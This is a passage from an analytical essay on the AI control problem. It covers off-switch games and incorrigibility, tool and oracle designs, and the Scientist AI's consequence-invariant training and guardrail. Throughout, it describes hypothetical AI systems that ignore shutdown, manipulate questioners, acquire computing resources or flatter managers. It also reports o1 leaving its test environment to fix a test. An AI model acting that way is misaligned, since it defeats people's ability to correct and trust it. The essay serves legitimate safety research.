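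*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a mistake of this kind can disable the switch. A system chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. One time in ten, the programmers have typed a plus instead of the minus, and the system values the risky option at 2 or 54. It then prefers the risky option whatever it learns about θ, and ignores any instruction to stop. The person therefore loses 50 in one case out of twenty, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 they could gain at best.

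A shutdown command that the system must obey restores a positive average of 0.9, but only if the system can't bypass the button. Rewarding the system for shutting down doesn't work well, because it shuts down even when nothing is wrong. Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on one small, verified module rather than on the whole prior and reward function being right. Testing might well catch a wrong sign, but Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failure and is harder to catch, because the system may behave well until a situation arises where the prior is wrong.

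Russell wanted machines to defer because nobody can write down the right reward function. Neth concludes that if people sometimes give misleading answers, whether a machine defers depends on its prior, and the right prior is presumably just as hard to write down. Neth also questions whether the machine would try to learn at all. The theorem assumes that it maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information that could mislead it, and exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable.

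Neth's objection defeats the claim that deference is guaranteed, but it does not show that a machine built this way would usually refuse to defer. In the first row of the table, even a very unreliable Harriet keeps control. The danger is greatest when the machine is confident about an irreversible action, which is also when people would most want it to ask first.

### Listening without obeying

In the off-switch game, Robbie can learn what Harriet wants only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, consult that source and decide for itself. Suppose Harriet is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and Robbie could judge the hotel from her old messages with an error rate of 5 per cent. By the formula above, waiting for her is worth 15.4 and relying on the messages is worth 16.7.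 Robbie therefore no longer has a reason to let her decide, even though he is still unsure what she wants.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call the extreme case the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that has learned everything it can from people may still be uncertain what they want. But nothing they do would reduce this uncertainty, so the machine has no reason to defer to them. It averages over the remaining possibilities and maximises the average, just as it would maximise a fixed objective.

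Russell accepts the mathematics behind this. He writes in *If We Succeed* that a machine unable to resolve its uncertainty can replace it with a definite average objective, and that his model differs from the standard one because the machine keeps receiving information about preferences while it runs. So uncertainty alone does not make a machine defer; it must also expect to learn from people. Russell can fairly reply that a machine which has learned everything correctly no longer needs an off switch, but this again relies on the prior. People's preferences also change, so a machine may always have more to learn about them, although it could learn much of this by watching people rather than obeying them.

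### What behaviour leaves open

The third principle has its own problem, because the same behaviour can fit different preferences. Suppose Harriet books an aisle seat on nine flights out of ten. She may prefer the aisle and occasionally make a mistake. She may prefer the window and find the booking form confusing. Or she may not care, and click on whatever the website offers first. All three explanations fit her bookings equally well, but a helpful assistant would book her an aisle seat if the first were true and a window seat if the second were.

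Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that any behaviour is compatible with any preferences, given a suitable account of how the person turns preferences into actions. Choosing the simplest explanation of the behaviour doesn't reveal the person's true preferences, because some badly wrong explanations are about as simple as the right one. More observations of the same kind don't help either, because the rival explanations predict the same behaviour.

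People face this problem too and mostly cope, because they assume that others are roughly like themselves. A machine could make similar assumptions, and the great deal that people write about their mistakes and regrets would help it choose which ones to make. The proof doesn't rule out learning preferences from behaviour combined with assumptions about human error, but those assumptions can't come from behaviour alone. If they are wrong, the machine may learn the wrong preferences however long it watches.

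A wrong model of people can also do harm when nobody makes a mistake. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure that could become either of two shapes. For the first shape, the only good move is to put the next block at the side. For the second, the side and the top are equally good. The person wants the first shape and puts the block at the side.

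Suppose the robot starts with a 30 per cent belief that the person wants the first shape, and assumes that people act as if they were alone. It infers that someone who wanted the second shape would also have chosen the side half the time. Its belief in the first shape rises only to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46 per cent, so it finishes the second shape. No move the person could have made on that turn would have prevented this. A robot that expects people to choose informative moves gets this right, because someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show how to compute this solution quickly for a special class of games, but in general exact solutions are intractable.

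### Means without ends

The uncertain machine still has a fixed final goal. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the robot "always has the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human". The robot tries to find out what people prefer, but not whether they ought to prefer it. Russell traces this idea of rationality to Aristotle, who wrote that we deliberate "not about ends, but about means". Müller and Cannon object to the paperclip maker on the grounds that a truly superior reasoner could reconsider its goal, and their objection therefore applies to Russell's machine too.

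Russell thinks objectives belong in people, and that a machine that revised its own ends would be harder to predict and control. But designers still have to answer some questions about ends that knowing exactly what everybody wants would not settle. Russell asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the same person in 2035, who may want different things. A machine could also gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, which the first principle does not clearly forbid. And it must weigh one person's preferences against another's, including those of people who enjoy others' suffering.

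### Building houses in Minecraft

For years researchers solved only small assistance games, usually with ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and an assistant that can't see the blueprint tries to help. Both earn a point for each block they correctly place or remove and lose one for each mistake.

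A standard reinforcement-learning method failed because the assistant mostly guessed wrong early in training and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped a little, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the blueprint and the person's next action, then uses those predictions to search for good moves.

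The researchers also needed a simulated person to train with. They recorded 18 sessions with five people and compared eight models of how people build. Models that assumed near-optimal play predicted real people badly and built much too fast. Models that only imitated the recordings built too slowly. The best choice combined imitation with planning. These are the results with that simulated person:

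| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

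This is good evidence that researchers can solve fairly large assistance games, and that uncertainty about the goal can make an assistant more useful. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the assistant had no off switch to disable and every true goal was a blueprint that the researchers could score exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare the assistant with one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, because that method is hard to apply to this game.

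### How close current training comes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback partly follows the third principle, since its reward model is learned from people's choices. But in the textbook account in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the system then optimises the learned reward, which is another fixed proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues add that rewarding a model for single answers that people rate highly discourages it from asking what the user wants, and that a model can get a high rating by fooling the rater.

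Developers can train models to ask clarifying questions. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewarded a language model for good ones, and the model's success rate on a set of dialogue tasks rose from 25.6 to 46.2 per cent. The behaviour looks like Russell's proposal but has a different cause. Another language model scored the questions, so the system may have learned that certain questions earn reward without keeping track of its uncertainty. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) is closer to Russell's proposal. It treats a conversation as an assistance game in which the user's intent is a piece of text, and the assistant uses a model of the user to work out which questions are worth asking.

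Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how to train a general chatbot in this way. A language model would play a user with a hidden task, and a second model, given the task, would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would not be rewarded for fooling the simulated user, but it could still be rewarded for fooling the judge, so the judge's errors would matter just as a reward model's do.

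Somebody must also supply the prior and the model of human action that Bayes' rule requires. In Minecraft, the prior came from a collection of houses and the model from a few hours of play. A general assistant needs a prior over everything people might want and a model of how they behave when they are tired, mistaken or lying. Unlike a fixed objective, a wrong prior can be corrected by evidence, as long as it gives the truth some probability. Errors in the model of human action are harder to fix, because a machine that misreads people will also misread their attempts to correct it.

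## Tools and oracles: proposals to leave the goal out

Some researchers propose building machines without goals, so that nobody has to specify an objective or a prior over human preferences. A tool AI is a system not intended to show goal-directed behaviour. An oracle AI is a system that only answers questions, and a pocket calculator is a superhuman oracle on a very narrow subject. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on both, an oracle may be a tool or a goal-directed system that people allow to act only by answering.

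### Google Maps as a model

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for tools in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was assessing the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute hoped to work out a utility function that a superintelligence could safely maximise. Karnofsky thought that probably nobody could do this. He reasoned that complicated plans usually fail without feedback, so he put the chance of a terrible outcome above 90 per cent even if a hundred of the world's most able people had checked the argument that the function was safe.

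He preferred software like Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. An agent, in Karnofsky's definition, runs two steps:

1. Calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given the existing data D.
2. Carry out A.

A tool runs the same first step, but its second step is to summarise the calculation for the user, including A's probable results and which other actions scored well. The program has no instruction to maximise anything in the world. It may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone.

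He thought programmers could make this swap in nearly all software. IBM's Watson, which gave its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily have displayed its top candidates with their scores. If a tool needs more data, it can recommend collecting some instead of going to get it. Engineers can use a tool to improve itself, stop after a set number of rounds, and have a better tool.

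The distinction suits Google Maps better than it suits language models. A language model outputs text, which becomes an action when a program runs it as a command instead of a person reading it as a report. Developers can leave the execution step out, as Karnofsky said, but anyone with access to the model can put it back with a short program. The summary step is also harder to trust than it was in 2012. Developers now train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so the way a model explains a plan is itself a result of optimising a proxy.

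### Services, and systems without preferences

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler applied a similar idea to the whole of AI development. He suggested thinking of AI systems as products that perform tasks, and called this model "comprehensive AI services" because one of the tasks would be to develop new services. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and progress would not depend on them.

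Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Drexler's report gives the example of a superhuman Google Translate that could handle puns in hundreds of languages without wanting to take over the world, or even to become a better translator. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers built a car, a crane and a gun separately. They could likewise build one AI service to invent things and another to run election campaigns. If somebody built a dangerous agent, people could use superhuman services to help detect and contain it. But Drexler warns that services could help criminals or be addictive, and writes that they "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling powerful agents.

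Part of this picture now looks dated, since a single language model can translate, write code and plan a campaign. This weakens Drexler's case less than it might seem, because he argued that a system with broad knowledge can still be given a narrow task. A company can give a general model one document to translate, and the model need not keep any memory of the job afterwards. Tasks with no obvious boundary are harder cases. Slate Star Codex mentions planning a defence against nuclear attack, which Drexler would still call a service, but which has few past examples to learn from and so needs something like common sense about the world.

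Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned the assumption that an intelligent system will have goals. The main support for this assumption comes from coherence arguments. Imagine an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny to swap what it has for something it prefers. A trader can keep offering it swaps until it has no money left. Agents whose preferences fit expected utility theory avoid this, so it seems that a superintelligence would have to maximise some utility function.

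*AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah's reply, points out that these arguments apply only to something that already has preferences. A translation program has no preferences among A, B and C, so it never pays the penny. The mathematics doesn't require an intelligent system to have such preferences, and programmers can write algorithms that select outputs without rating their consequences. Shah does not claim to know how to build a superintelligence this way. His argument, like Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, shows only what is possible, and he expects a superintelligence to be goal-directed by default because goal-directed systems are economically efficient.

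### The cheapest way to shorten a waiting list

In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom replies that a powerful search can be dangerous even if nobody gave the system a goal. A tool that searches for plans needs a criterion for a good plan, and it may find a plan that meets the criterion in a way nobody intended.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 people waiting for an operation and asks a planner for the cheapest way to cut the list to 100. The planner can only print its answer. The answer might depend on how widely it searches:

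| Plans compared | Cheapest plan found | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Hire more surgeons | £4,000,000 |
| 1,000 | Rent idle operating theatres at weekends | £2,500,000 |
| 100,000 | Send every patient a form on Friday and remove anyone who has not returned it by Sunday | £2,000 |

The last plan treats nobody, though the planner has no desire to harm patients and nothing to gain from the plan. The length of the list was a bad proxy for what the hospital wanted, and a wider search exposed the difference. Leaving out the goal did not remove the specification problem here, but it gave the hospital a chance to notice the problem before sending the forms, which an agent would have sent itself.

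How much this chance helps depends on the person reading the plan. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, pointed out in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that harmful plans could fill the top of a long list. Suppose 50 harmful plans rank above the first acceptable one. A manager reads down the list, has a 2 per cent chance of missing the harm in each harmful plan, and adopts the first plan that looks fine. The probability of adopting a harmful one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 per cent. With five harmful plans it is about 10 per cent. A sensible manager would rewrite the question after reading the first few, and Armstrong agreed that a list of terrible plans would help with this.

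His more serious point is that an effective plan for something large would read more like "fund this laboratory, email this politician, type these commands" than "kill everyone". People would have to rely on the tool's summary of where the plan leads, so somebody must specify what makes a summary good. If the criterion is that people will later agree it was good, a plan that alters their minds would score well. Armstrong concluded that the criterion for summaries takes the place of the utility function. People can't solve this by comparing sample summaries either, because they don't know which ones describe the plans accurately.

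This is convincing for plans whose effects nobody can check, but less so for the hospital, where the manager can ask how many of the 1,000 patients will have their operation. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a preview helps most when the system can identify a feature of the outcome that might bother you but can't predict whether it would. If the system is wrong about your values and can't detect where, it won't be able to tell which features to point out.

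### When the search has to plan itself

Bostrom also argues that the search may start to behave like an agent. A sophisticated planner has to plan its own work, including which methods to try, what data to gather and how to use its computing time. One possible plan is to acquire more computers and stop anybody from interrupting, and he expects such plans to appear once the software is capable enough. He therefore suggests it may be safer to build an agent on purpose, with a goal its designers have thought about, than to let agent-like behaviour emerge by accident.

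For this to happen, the part of the program that manages the search must be able to act outside the program and must count such actions among its options, which is much more than it takes to print a bad plan. A route planner decides which roads to examine next and has no option to buy a server, but a coding model with internet access and a budget does. Bostrom's warning is therefore as much about which options a search considers as about how powerful it is, and engineers have some control over those options.

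In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong describes how a tool could lead to an agent even when its search stays within its limits. A plan should make the best use of its owner's resources, such as money, energy and influence, and the AI itself may be the most effective of these. For almost any goal, then, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step need not be explicit in the plan. It might be a by-product, or the plan might require people to consult the tool at every step, so that they end up carrying out its decisions.

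If the hospital rules out the form, for example, the planner may find that renting theatres costs £2.5 million when staff make the bookings and £2.2 million when the planner makes them. It ranks the second plan higher because it is cheaper, so the "want" in the title is misleading. A tool told to do something finite and stop would stop, as readers of the essay objected, but the plan it had already printed could still recommend an agent. A manager can refuse, but saving £300,000 is a good reason to accept, and a manager might well have had the same idea without the planner's help.

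### Does intelligence need an objective?

Russell rejects the idea of leaving objectives out. "Without objectives, there is no intelligence", he writes, because any action is then as good as any other and the machine may as well generate random numbers. It would also have no reason to prefer a human paradise to a planet covered in paperclips. Yudkowsky made a related point about oracles in a passage that *Superintelligence 15* reproduces. He argues that good answers are a tiny fraction of possible outputs, so something has to steer the system towards them, and that the system needs goals even to decide how to think.

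Any useful system needs some criterion for its outputs, but the criterion need not be a goal about the world. A multiplication program must give 391 for 17 × 23, so it has a standard of correctness, and its outputs are far better than random numbers. That standard applies to numbers and doesn't rank states of the world, so preventing a shutdown would not help the program meet it. Russell's argument rules out only a machine with no criterion at all, and none of the proposals discussed here describes such a machine. Karnofsky's tool has its parameter P, and Drexler's services have their tasks.

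The argument does show that designers can't avoid specifying something. A translation service needs a standard for good translations. If that standard is Wiener's test of translating the Danish back into English, the service may produce Danish that no Dane understands. The specification would then be wrong even though the system has no goals about the world, but the company could switch the service off and try again. Premise 2 of the original argument therefore still applies to such a system, but premise 4 does not.

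### What an oracle gains from easier questions

Russell's other reply concerns oracles that do have an objective. He describes an oracle that can answer only yes or no, or give a probability. It can read all human information but has no direct access to the internet. If its objective is to give accurate answers in a reasonable time, it has an incentive to acquire more computing power and to control its questioners so that they ask only simple questions.

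Suppose the oracle scores 1 point for a correct answer and loses 0.1 for every hour it takes. On hard questions it takes two hours and is right 70 per cent of the time, so it averages 0.5. On easy ones it averages 0.99. Its overall average is about 0.75 if people ask equal numbers of each, and 0.94 if they ask nine easy questions for every hard one. The oracle could therefore raise its average by replying "50 per cent" to every hard question until people stopped asking them.

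This incentive exists only if the score adds up over many questions and the system chooses answers partly for their effect on later ones. The Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is an attempt to train predictors that don't choose answers for their later effects. Even if each answer is scored separately, the oracle still has an incentive to get more computers. If extra hardware cut the two hours to one, the hard question it is answering would be worth 0.6 instead of 0.5.

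Russell thinks there might be solutions, particularly if designers restrict oracles to provably sound logical or probabilistic calculations, so that they output only conclusions their information supports. But some process must still choose which of countless valid calculations to do next, and that process has an incentive to reason quickly and so to acquire computers. Soundness doesn't prevent this, because it constrains only the oracle's answers. Russell adds that nobody has yet invented a firewall that is secure against ordinary humans.

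Some answers can be checked without trusting the system that produced them. Mathematicians can run a formal proof through checking programs without knowing what motives, if any, the system that found it had. But no program can check the answer to whether autonomous weapons should be banned, which is one of Russell's examples of a question for an oracle.

Even so, Russell preferred that developers build oracles before agents. In 2018 the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley held a workshop and asked what people would do if they knew for certain that superintelligent AI was less than a decade away. Russell answered that he would persuade developers to hold off on general-purpose agents and build an oracle instead, while researchers worked on making oracles provably safe. He thought developers might accept this restriction because a superintelligent oracle would still be worth trillions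 of dollars. He also thought researchers would have a better chance of finishing in time, because an oracle is almost certainly easier to control than an agent that chooses its own actions in the world. This preference is consistent with his criticisms of oracles, since he considered both machines dangerous.

### Which systems the replies reach

The replies to goal-free designs differ a good deal in scope:

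| System | Needs a standard for good output | Can return a harmful plan | Scores better by influencing people or gaining resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Yes | No | No |
| Translator trained on examples | Yes | Only if the original contains one | No |
| Planner that ranks plans | Yes | Yes | Depends on how it scores them |
| Oracle scored on accuracy and speed over time | Yes | If someone asks for a plan | Yes |

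Only the need for some standard applies to every row. The harmful plans Bostrom describes arise in systems that search over plans, and the oracle's incentives arise in systems scored on results.

Whether a planner gains by persuading the manager who uses it depends on how its designers define its score. Suppose plan A would treat 900 patients and has a 60 per cent chance of being adopted by the manager. Plan B would treat only 700, but with a flattering description it has a 95 per cent chance. If the score is the expected number of patients treated after the planner displays a plan, A scores 540 and B scores 665, so the planner displays B with the flattering description. If the score is the number treated assuming the manager adopts the plan, A scores 900 and B scores 700, so the planner displays A, and persuasion would not raise either score.

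Drexler draws this distinction and concludes that advice can be good without being optimised to make people accept it. This answers much of Armstrong's worry about seductive plans. The distinction doesn't help with the forms, because a planner that assumes the manager will adopt its plan still ranks the forms first if it scores plans by the length of the list. Competition may also favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing, as Drexler concedes, since a company that sells advice earns more when customers like the advice.

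### The pressure to build agents

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will buy agents instead of tools, because they want tasks done rather than advice on how to do them, and because a human who must approve every step eventually becomes the slowest part of the process. If everyone buys agents, safe tools won't be much use as a safeguard.

For example, suppose an AI system takes 50 minutes to do a job and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. Skipping the check saves a sixth of the total time. If the system becomes 100 times faster, the job and the check together take 10.5 minutes, and skipping the check cuts that to half a minute, which is 21 times faster. So as the system gets faster, the same 10-minute check slows the work by a larger factor.

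The check may also become less useful. In "advanced chess", people play alongside chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Gwern recounts that by about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The analogy works well for errors of calculation but poorly for wrong objectives, because everyone agrees on what winning at chess means, and the human players never had to ask whether the program had the right objective.

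Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run and how long to think can learn more from less. Gwern adds that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, since an agent can always restrict itself to answering questions. The claim about learning is well supported, but choosing the next experiment doesn't require a goal beyond that experiment. The comparison between the best agent and the best tool ignores the harm an agent could do if it goes wrong. Shah makes this point in reply to a similar objection: a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less economically efficient, provided people recognise the risk. But the company that deploys the agent keeps the profit and bears only part of the harm.

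Drexler sees little competitive incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. This is plausible for a decision a board makes twice a year, when waiting a week for human review does almost no harm, but less so for the thousands of small decisions in a software project, where AI developers have concentrated.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it. It adds that training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, and cites OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the development of superintelligence, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, which builds agentic systems,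 describe the same pressure in *From AGI to ASI*. They expect tasks that still require humans to become economic bottlenecks, which raises the pressure to automate those tasks too.

They also list work that AI systems have already done. One project translated the roughly 500,000 lines of Bun, a software tool, into another programming language in under two weeks. At one minute per line, a person approving every line would need more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. In another project, a system found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted repairs. Russell's hope that developers might settle for oracles looks much less realistic than it did in 2018.

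The Linux repairs were drafts, however, so people still decide whether to use them. A system that works alone for two weeks and then submits a draft is an agent while it works, but for the person who receives the draft it is rather like Karnofsky's tool. Reviewing the draft can catch a bad repair, but it can't prevent harm the system has already done while working.

Karnofsky replied to the argument from competition that somebody who launches an agent to get ahead of rivals is already ignoring ordinary caution, and would be unlikely to use a theory of safe goals if it slowed the project down. Competition is therefore as much a problem for Bostrom's and Russell's remedies as it is for tools. He concluded that the right response was security measures to prevent people from launching unsafe agents.

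## Predictors trained without regard to the effects of their answers

Russell's oracle could raise its score by steering its questioners, because its score accumulated over later questions. Developers could remove that incentive by never scoring a system on anything that happens after it answers. The Scientist AI is the most developed design of this kind. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train one and proves a theorem about its safety. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award in 2018, is scientific director of LawZero, the nonprofit trying to build it.

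The design responds to what Bengio and colleagues call implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. They trace it to two stages of ordinary training, in which language models first learn to imitate people, who have goals, and developers then reward answers for their effect on the people who rate them. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goals and the means to act. They want to keep the intelligence, restrict the means and leave out the goals. The core of the system is a predictor that takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true.

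### Keeping "x" apart from "someone claimed x"

Before training starts, software rewrites the data. It records direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts. It turns nearly everything else into communication acts, which are records that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's false claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards becomes a true record that the society's FAQ stated this in 2025.

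The predictor learns by explaining these records. Whenever somebody asserts x, training also makes the predictor assign a probability to x itself, as a latent variable that the data don't show directly. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. Suppose 70 per cent of such products are safe, and companies call their product safe 99 per cent of the time when it is and 90 per cent of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the statement raises the probability that the product is safe only from 70 to 72 per cent. A system that imitated company statements would call the product safe 96 per cent of the time.

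Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to rely mostly on latent facts, because one fact can explain many records. If a drug causes headaches, that fact explains patients' complaints, doctors' notes and warnings in a dozen languages. This is plausible for drugs but less clear for questions about what people want, because there the data usually contain only what people have said, as Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2026. The predictor might then learn to treat "x is true" as meaning "well-informed people usually say x", which would be imitation again. Bengio and colleagues present their expectation as an assumption to test, for instance by paraphrasing or translating a question and checking whether the predictor's answer stays the same.

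### Training towards a posterior

The ideal answer to a question is the Bayesian posterior:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context supplied with it, Dₙ is the set of n records and P₀ is the prior. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, so a neural network Q approximates it. Training minimises an objective J(Q), which is zero if Q matches the posterior on every question and positive otherwise. Q can answer directly, or a component called the Explainer can first propose relevant statements. Q then estimates the probabilities of these statements and averages over them.

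Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest in the limited sense that it depends only on the prior, the data and the question, not on the effects of the answer. It may still be wrong if the data are poor.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

This limited honesty matters most when a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a widely trusted system publishes the probability of a run on a bank. If the published figure is below 50 per cent, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 5 per cent. If it is higher, they panic and the chance is 99 per cent.

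Suppose also that the developers wait to see what happens and score the forecast by its squared error. If the system publishes q and the chance of a run is then p, the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The best low forecast is 5 per cent, with an expected loss of 0.0475. The best high forecast is 99 per cent, with an expected loss of 0.0099. Each forecast is accurate once the system has published it, but training on this score favours predicting the run, because the outcome is more certain after the high forecast. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares this to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the match.

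A false forecast can also score best. Suppose instead that the chance of a run is 10 per cent plus half the published figure. The only forecast that remains accurate after publication is 20 per cent, which has an expected loss of 0.16. A forecast of 0 per cent is false, because the chance of a run is then 10 per cent, but its expected loss is only 0.10.

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so an honest forecast gets the best expected score as long as it can't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when a forecast can affect the outcome, the one with the best expected score is generally not honest. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs rules that remove the incentive to manipulate in a model with two possible outcomes. Oesterheld and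 colleagues show that if there are only two outcomes and the forecast has limited influence, a suitable rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to one that stays accurate after publication. They also prove that no rule can do this in general for more than two outcomes. In the first bank example, both forecasts would be accurate after publication, so a rule that rewards such accuracy doesn't rule out the panic.

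The Scientist AI instead uses consequence-invariant training, in which nothing may reward or penalise a predictor for what its deployed answers bring about, or for what anyone expects or hopes they will bring about. This applies to the training objective, each update and the choice of which version to keep. The predictor can learn from records of past bank runs, including runs that a forecast set off, and training penalises it for explaining them badly. But training doesn't reward it for a run next week, because no update depends on whether one happens. If there is a run, developers may add it to the data for a later predictor.

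The predictor must still account for the fact that forecasts can cause runs. The software around it, called the scaffold, therefore queries it for the chance of a run *if* a given figure were published. The predictor gives 5 per cent for low figures and 99 per cent for high ones, so only 5 and 99 would remain accurate after publication. The scaffold must choose between them by an explicit rule that people can audit. If the rule is to pick the figure with the lower predicted risk of harm, the scaffold publishes 5 per cent.

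Training then no longer favours the panic, but a person had to write the rule that prevents it. The method also relies on good answers to hypothetical questions. If no trusted system has ever announced a bank run, the data provide little evidence of what would follow, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem.

A company could also bring the old incentive back by accident. If it retires predictors whose public forecasts turned out badly and copies the design of those that did well, it is selecting predictors for the effects of their forecasts, even if no single training run does so. The requirement forbids choosing between versions of a predictor this way, but a company that sells forecasts would find it hard to ignore its own track record.

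Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically, as a symmetry. If a relabelling of future events leaves the past and the prior unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled copy in the same way. One such relabelling swaps heads and tails for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the symmetry with a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor forecasts a chance of "up" between 25 and 75 per cent, that becomes the actual chance. A predictor could steer the number to 10 by forecasting 75 per cent whenever the number is below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it is above. A predictor with the symmetry can't do this, because if it pushes the number up from 5 it must push it down equally hard from −5. It could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. They acknowledge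 this, and add that outsiders would find it hard to test whether a training process has the symmetry.

### The guardrail

A predictor with no stake in outcomes would answer questions about poisons as readily as questions about rain. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold therefore asks the same predictor how much the release would raise the probability of a harmful event H, which the designers define. It compares the log-odds, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)):

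Δ = logit Q(H | release the answer) − logit Q(H | withhold it)

If Δ reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives a probability of 55 per cent, but also estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without the answer is 1 per cent, releasing it multiplies the odds of harm by about 42, so Δ is about 3.7. The scaffold would withhold the answer under any sensible threshold.

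This arrangement assumes that silence is safe, but silence would be dangerous for a system that issues flood warnings. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis. More generally, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that efficient external filters can't catch everything harmful for every possible model.

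### The safety theorem

The guardrail is only as good as the predictor's estimates of harm. Training might produce a predictor that underestimates harm in just the cases where its answers do damage. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe, compared with never answering anything. They prove that at every training step t,

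νₜ(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The terms mean the following:

- νₜ(dangerous) is the probability that the predictor is dangerous after t steps of training.
- R_shell measures how common dangerous predictors are before training. Sort all the predictors that random initialisation could produce into narrow bands by their training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous ones in any band.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band.

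If in every band at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. This is because the share of dangerous predictors within each band after training is at most the product of these two bounds, C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands can't be higher.

The inequality itself needs only a finite C_bad and a training process that never reaches predictors which random initialisation could not have produced. To conclude that a real system is safe, Bengio and colleagues also need these assumptions:

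- Dangerous predictors are rare in every band, including the bands of very accurate predictors.
- Training is consequence-invariant, so that nothing in it points towards the dangerous ones.
- The prior and the data are neutral, meaning that nobody chose them to steer the system's answers towards some outcome.
- The posterior is the only minimum of the training objective, and the objective gives enough weight to questions about harm.
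- The guardrail would keep the total risk below A_safe if it used the exact posterior.

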